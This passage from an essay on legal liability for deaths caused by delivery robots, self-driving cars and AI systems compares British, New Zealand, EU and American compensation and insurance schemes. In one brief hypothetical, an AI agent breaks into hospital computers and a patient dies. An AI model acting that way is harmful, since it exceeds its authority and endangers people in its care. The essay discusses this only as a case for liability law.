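It is unclear whether the delivery company has to insure the robot. A transport minister, Lord Hendy (2025), wrote to a fellow peer that pavement robots are likely to be "mechanically propelled vehicles". He said they are also likely to be motor vehicles if their makers intend them for the road, which in law includes the pavement, but that no court had tested the point. If he is right, the company needs motor insurance, but an ordinary policy covers only the liability of whoever uses the vehicle, so the family would still have to prove that the user was liable. The walking charity Living Streets, in *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal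 framework* (2026), complained that robots were operating in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and other cities without any national rules. A month earlier, the minister Simon Lightwood had told Parliament, in *Delivery Services* (2026), that the government had approved none of these operations. He promised a new legal category for low-speed, zero-emission vehicles.

### Insurers that pay first

Self-driving cars have had their own scheme since 2018, at least on paper. Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes, or partly causes, an accident while driving itself. The family does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective.

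Section 6 of the Act connects this to the dependants' claim by treating the death as if the insurer's own "wrongful act, neglect or default" had caused it. The insurer has done nothing wrong, but this fiction makes the whole of the Fatal Accidents Act 1976 apply, with the same list of dependants and the same damages. It also satisfies the derivative condition, because the victim could have claimed from the insurer if he had survived.

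A second fiction deals with the victim's own fault. To reduce damages, a court has to compare the victim's fault with someone else's, and a car cannot be at fault. The Act therefore treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault for this purpose. If a pedestrian stepped out while looking at his phone, the judge can reduce his family's damages in the usual way.

Once a judgment or settlement has fixed the amount, the insurer can recover it from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It normally has two years to start that claim. If it recovers more than it paid the family, it must pay them the difference, which gives some protection to a family that settled for too little. The insurer and the manufacturer may still argue about difficult software questions, but they do so after the family has its money, and both can afford experts.

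The insurer must also pay a pedestrian's family even if the car's owner tampered with the software or ignored a critical update. It can then try to recover the money from the owner. Only people insured under the policy can lose their cover for those reasons.

The scheme has two weak points. The Act does not define "caused", so an insurer could argue that a man who jumped in front of a car that braked perfectly was the only cause of his death. The family must also show that the car was driving itself, and the manufacturer may hold the data that would prove it. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport said it was considering whether to make companies keep this data for 39 months. That would cover the three years a family has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the records. The Department was also considering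 a duty to share data with insurers, which the Law Commissions had recommended and Parliament had left to later regulations.

### An empty list

The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully. This part of the Act came into force in April 2021, but in May 2026 the official page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, still listed no vehicles.

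The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complained in February 2026 that the Act was "not currently operating as Parliament intended". It pointed out that software already controls the steering and speed of some cars on British roads under a driver's supervision. Those cars do not meet the Act's definition, because a vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it. *Liability to Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, instead attributes the empty list largely to a lack of automated vehicles.

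The association wants strict liability for every vehicle with automated driving features, whether or not they were switched on, and for remote driving. Its case is strongest when the supervising driver was careful. Suppose a car on a driver-assistance system swerves and kills a cyclist before the driver can react. The driver was not negligent, so the cyclist's family has to prove that the car was defective, which the 2018 Act was meant to spare them. But extending the Act to accidents with the system switched off would make payment depend on what equipment the car had, even if it played no part in the death.

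London's first robotaxi service adds nothing to the list either. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, but they licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a human driver has to sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The cars still carried drivers in November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (2026). If one of the cars killed somebody, the family would probably begin with an ordinary claim against the driver, whose insurer would pay if the driver had been careless.

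That may soon change. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) explains that a company that wants to pilot vehicles without a safety driver must get them listed under the 2018 Act. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will then abolish the list and apply the insurer's liability to any vehicle the government has authorised as self-driving. Liability will depend on whether an authorised automation feature was engaged, which is a simpler test than whether anyone needed to monitor the vehicle. Simmons & Simmons expect most of the 2024 Act to take effect in the second half of 2027.

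None of this would help the family of the man on the pavement. The transport secretary can list a vehicle only if it may lawfully drive itself on a road or in another public place, and an 1835 statute still bans driving carriages on footways. Unless Parliament legalises pavement robots and brings them into the scheme, the families of people they kill will have less protection than the families of people killed by driverless taxis.

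### Fixed sums from the employer

Half a century after the Act of 1846, the *Workmen's Compensation Act 1897* made employers in certain trades, including railways, mines and factories, pay compensation for accidents to workers "arising out of and in the course of the employment". Families no longer had to prove that the employer had been careless, and a fellow worker's carelessness no longer defeated their claim. A widow like the guard's, who got nothing under the rule of common employment, could now claim.

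In exchange, she received much less than a passenger's widow might. A jury had awarded Pym's family £13,000 in 1861. Under the bill's scale of payments, printed in Hansard, a dead worker's dependants would receive three years of his earnings or £150, whichever was larger, up to £300. The family of a guard earning 25 shillings a week would receive £195. The family of a signalman on 14 shillings, like the one at Kentish Town, would receive the minimum of £150, because three years of his wages came to £109.

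If the worker left no dependants, the employer paid only for medical care and burial, up to £10. The Act therefore had the same gap as the dependants' claim, since both required almost no payment when a young single person died.

Even with fixed sums, employers and insurers went to court for decades over whether accidents arose "out of" the job, for instance when a worker was hurt on a break or while disobeying an order. The first Act also let an employer refuse to pay if the worker's serious and wilful misconduct had caused the accident. Parliament removed that defence for fatal accidents in 1906 and extended the scheme to most other jobs. A state insurance scheme replaced it in 1948.

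A modern version would make the delivery company pay because its robot killed someone in the course of business. The family would not have to claim against the manufacturer or the software developer, or prove a defect. But it would receive three years of the man's take-home pay, or £120,000, which is less than a fifth of what it could win in court.

### Public funds in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand went furthest in replacing lawsuits with a public scheme. In 1967 a royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse described the negligence claim as a lottery and recommended replacing it. Since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has paid for accidental injuries and deaths regardless of fault. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners provide much of the money, and taxes cover people who do not work. In return, the law bars families from suing for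 compensation over anything the scheme covers.

When a working parent dies, the partner receives 60 per cent of the weekly compensation the parent would have received if disabled. That compensation is usually 80 per cent of earnings up to a cap, so the partner receives 48 per cent of earnings and each child another 16 per cent. The partner's payments last for at least five years, or until the youngest child turns 18 if that is later. The family also receives a funeral grant of about NZ$8,000, and one-off grants of about NZ$8,000 for the partner and half that for each child.

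If New Zealand's percentages applied to the take-home pay of the man killed by the robot, his partner would get £19,200 a year and each child £6,400. With children aged six and nine, the payments would total about £365,000 over twelve years.

The scheme would probably also cover the sepsis case. New Zealand pays for "treatment injuries", which include harm caused by the failure of a tool used in treatment. The family would have to show that the failure killed her. The scheme would not cover most of the chatbot deaths. It generally pays for suicide only if it resulted from a mental injury that the scheme covers, and a mental illness brought on by months of conversation would not normally qualify.

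Britain has a much narrower fund for people killed or severely disabled by certain vaccines. Parliament created the vaccine damage payment in 1979, after parents campaigned over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Ministers set the single, tax-free payment at £120,000 in 2007. A family can still sue the manufacturer, but a court counts the payment towards any damages.

The payment does not depend on earnings or dependants. If a similar fund covered delivery robots, the parents of a 16-year-old schoolboy would receive £120,000, about six times what they could recover now.

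A family must still show that the vaccine probably caused the death. By November 2024, about 17,500 people had claimed over Covid vaccines. The scheme had approved fewer than 200 of these claims, although many were still undecided. Most of the people it refused had failed to prove causation. A no-fault scheme does little for a family whose main difficulty is proving what caused the death.

### The same death under each scheme

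The table shows each scheme as if it covered delivery robots, although at present only the dependants' claim and New Zealand's fund would. The times are rough estimates for a straightforward case.

| Scheme | What the family must prove | Time to payment | Sum | Pressure on the software developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants' claim | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused the death | One to five years | £677,120 | Strong if the family sues it, and documents may come out |
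| Insurer pays first | The robot was driving itself and at least partly caused the death | Months | £677,120 | Strong only if the insurer pursues it |
| Fixed sum from the business | The robot killed him while the business was using it | Weeks or months | £120,000 | Weak, unless the business changes supplier or makes it contribute |
| New Zealand's fund | He died in an accident | Weeks | About £365,000 over twelve years, plus grants | Very weak |
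| A fund like the vaccine scheme | The robot probably caused the death | Often more than a year | £120,000 | Weak, unless developers pay a levy that rises with deaths |

The insurer scheme is clearly the best for this family because it pays as much as a successful lawsuit and requires much less proof. It works well for robots because there is usually little doubt about what hit the victim. If the same rule covered chatbots, an insurer would still contest whether the chatbot had caused a suicide, and the family would be arguing about the same messages and psychiatric history as before.

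### Proposals for AI developers

The European Parliament proposed something close to the insurer scheme in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for the harm their systems caused and would have needed insurance. If people died, the operator would have owed up to €2 million per incident, including funeral costs and the support that the dead had a legal duty to provide. The European Commission did not adopt the plan.

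In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using damages to prevent disasters. He argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be strictly liable for the resulting harm. He also wants developers to carry insurance, because a company that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to worry about larger losses.

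Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to cover. Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, which is equivalent to 100 expected deaths. The developer would never pay for those deaths after the disaster, since it would be bankrupt and the courts might not be working. If the same flaw is also likely to cause ten ordinary fatal accidents, Weil would add the cost of ten deaths to the damages for each accident.

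The logic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate a one-in-10,000 risk that experts dispute. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil would have to persuade them to drop that requirement. One family would also receive a sum based mostly on the danger to everybody else, so a legislature might reasonably send part of it to a public fund.

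In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that the developer alone should be liable for an AI catastrophe or a near miss, up to a limit, and should have to insure against it. His model is nuclear law, which directs claims to the plant's operator so that victims do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty valve. The limit protects the developer, however, and victims would depend on the government for compensation above it.

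American legislators have proposed several changes, and none of the bills below appears to have become law.

- The AI LEAD Act, the bill that Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain technical information. In the sepsis case, the family might be left with a claim against the hospital alone.
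- A Rhode Island bill of 2025 would make developers strictly liable to people who were not using the system, if the system did something that would have been a legal wrong for a human and no user intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. That would help the family of the hospital patient killed when an AI agent broke into the computers. The bill did not pass that year.

Meanwhile, some insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, including bodily injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in some of its policies for company directors and professional firms. Other companies, including Munich Re, sell AI cover, but usually for systems that fail to perform as promised. The *Financial Times* reported in October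 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, little more than the verdict in *Benavides*.

These exclusions matter most when the defendant is small. A family might win its case against a clinic that used a chatbot to advise patients, and then find that the clinic's policy excluded the claim. English law lets a claimant pursue an insolvent company's insurer directly, but only on the terms of the policy. A rule requiring AI companies to buy insurance would therefore achieve little unless it also stopped insurers from using these exclusions against victims, as the 2018 Act does for cars.

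### Cost, innovation and deterrence

A no-fault scheme for robots looks affordable, although opponents of such schemes worry about the cost. If a fleet of 10,000 robots killed one person a year and each death cost £677,120, the insurer would need to charge about £68 a year per robot, plus its expenses. No-fault payment also saves money on lawyers. In 1978 a British royal commission under Lord Pearson estimated that delivering each £1 of injury damages through the courts cost about 85p, compared with about 11p for each £1 of social security.

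Chatbot deaths are harder to cover with a fund because so many people use chatbots. More than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If an eighth of the world's population uses AI and users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 90,000 of those who die each year would be users even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone. Paying each family £120,000 without asking what caused the death would cost nearly £11 billion a year. A fund would therefore need to decide whether a chatbot caused each death, and it would probably reject most claims, as the vaccine scheme has.

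The objection about innovation is broader. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators tend to panic about new technology and pass detailed rules that soon go out of date. He adds that large companies help write these rules and can afford to follow them, while small competitors cannot. Because "harm is still harm," he thinks judges can deal with AI well enough by applying the general law of negligence and fraud.

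The 2018 Act gives Dickinson some support, since Parliament wrote special rules for a list that then stayed empty for at least five years. Compulsory insurance could also hurt small developers, which have no safety record to show an insurer. But the history of wrongful death weakens his case for leaving the law to judges, who created the rule in *Baker v Bolton* and later the rule of common employment. Parliament had to remove both. The 1846 Act lasted partly because it did not mention railways, so his preference for general rules is more persuasive than his preference for judges.

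The most serious objection is that insurance and public funds weaken the incentive to be careful. A developer whose insurer pays every claim may not care how many claims there are, and New Zealand's levies put almost no pressure on a foreign software company. Insurers can charge dangerous customers more and refuse to cover the worst, but they need years of claims to judge who is dangerous, and an AI model may be obsolete within months.

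Evidence on whether workers' compensation reduces deaths is mixed. The economic historian Price Fishback found in 1987 that death rates in American coal mines rose after states introduced it, perhaps because mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise miners closely. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that without it, deaths in American workplaces around 1980 would have been at least a fifth higher. By then, benefits were larger and big employers' premiums depended on their accident records. This suggests that the effect on safety depends on whether the company that can prevent a death pays for it.

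### An 1846 Act for AI deaths

No legislature has proposed the combination that follows. It is an inference from the schemes above about how Parliament could adapt the 1846 Act.

The main change would be to the opening clause, which requires a family to find the person "who would have been liable". When a robot, vehicle or AI agent directly causes a death, the statute could make the business using it pay first, through its insurer, and treat the system's behaviour as that business's wrongful act. This would extend the rule in section 6 of the 2018 Act and remove the advantage a company now gains by replacing a careless employee with software. The business could then recover the money from the manufacturer or the model's developer, so that whoever could have prevented the death would bear the cost.

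The statute would need a different rule for chatbots and other systems that only give advice. Because so many users would have died anyway, a family should still have to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this contributed to the death. But the company should have to keep the conversations and the version of the model for 39 months after it learns of a death, and give them to the family. If it lost or deleted them, the court could presume they would have supported the claim.

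The damages would have to change too, because an easier claim is worth little to parents who can recover only £20,120. Parliament could set a minimum sum for a partner, child or parent, whether or not they had relied on the dead person for money. The £120,000 vaccine payment could be a starting point, but the amount is a political choice. A minimum would give companies more financial reason to protect teenagers and young single adults. The Law Commission's general category of dependants would allow claims by people such as the unmarried partner of twenty-three months.

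Some businesses would have no insurance, and a family might never discover who was running a system built on a freely downloaded model. British motor insurers already fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. AI companies could fund a similar bureau through a levy based on the deaths linked to their products. Collecting the levy from a foreign developer would be difficult unless Parliament made payment a condition of selling to British customers, and that condition would not apply to a developer that gives its model away.
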